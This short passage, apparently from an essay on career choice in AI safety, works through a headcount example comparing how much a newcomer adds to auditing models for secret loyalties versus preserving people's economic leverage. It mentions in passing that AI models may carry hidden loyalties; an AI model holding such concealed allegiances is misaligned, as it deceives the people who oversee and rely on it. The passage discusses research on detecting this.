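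Even rough answers could change someone's choice of work. Suppose five specialists audit models for secret loyalties, and AI safety researchers add the equivalent of 30 more people working on the same problem. Suppose also that three specialists study how to preserve people's economic leverage, and ordinary economists add useful work equivalent to that of seven more people. A newcomer would add about 3% to the first group's effort and 10% to the second's. A headcount for the whole narrow problem would hide this difference, which someone trained in both economics and machine learning would need to know before choosing.
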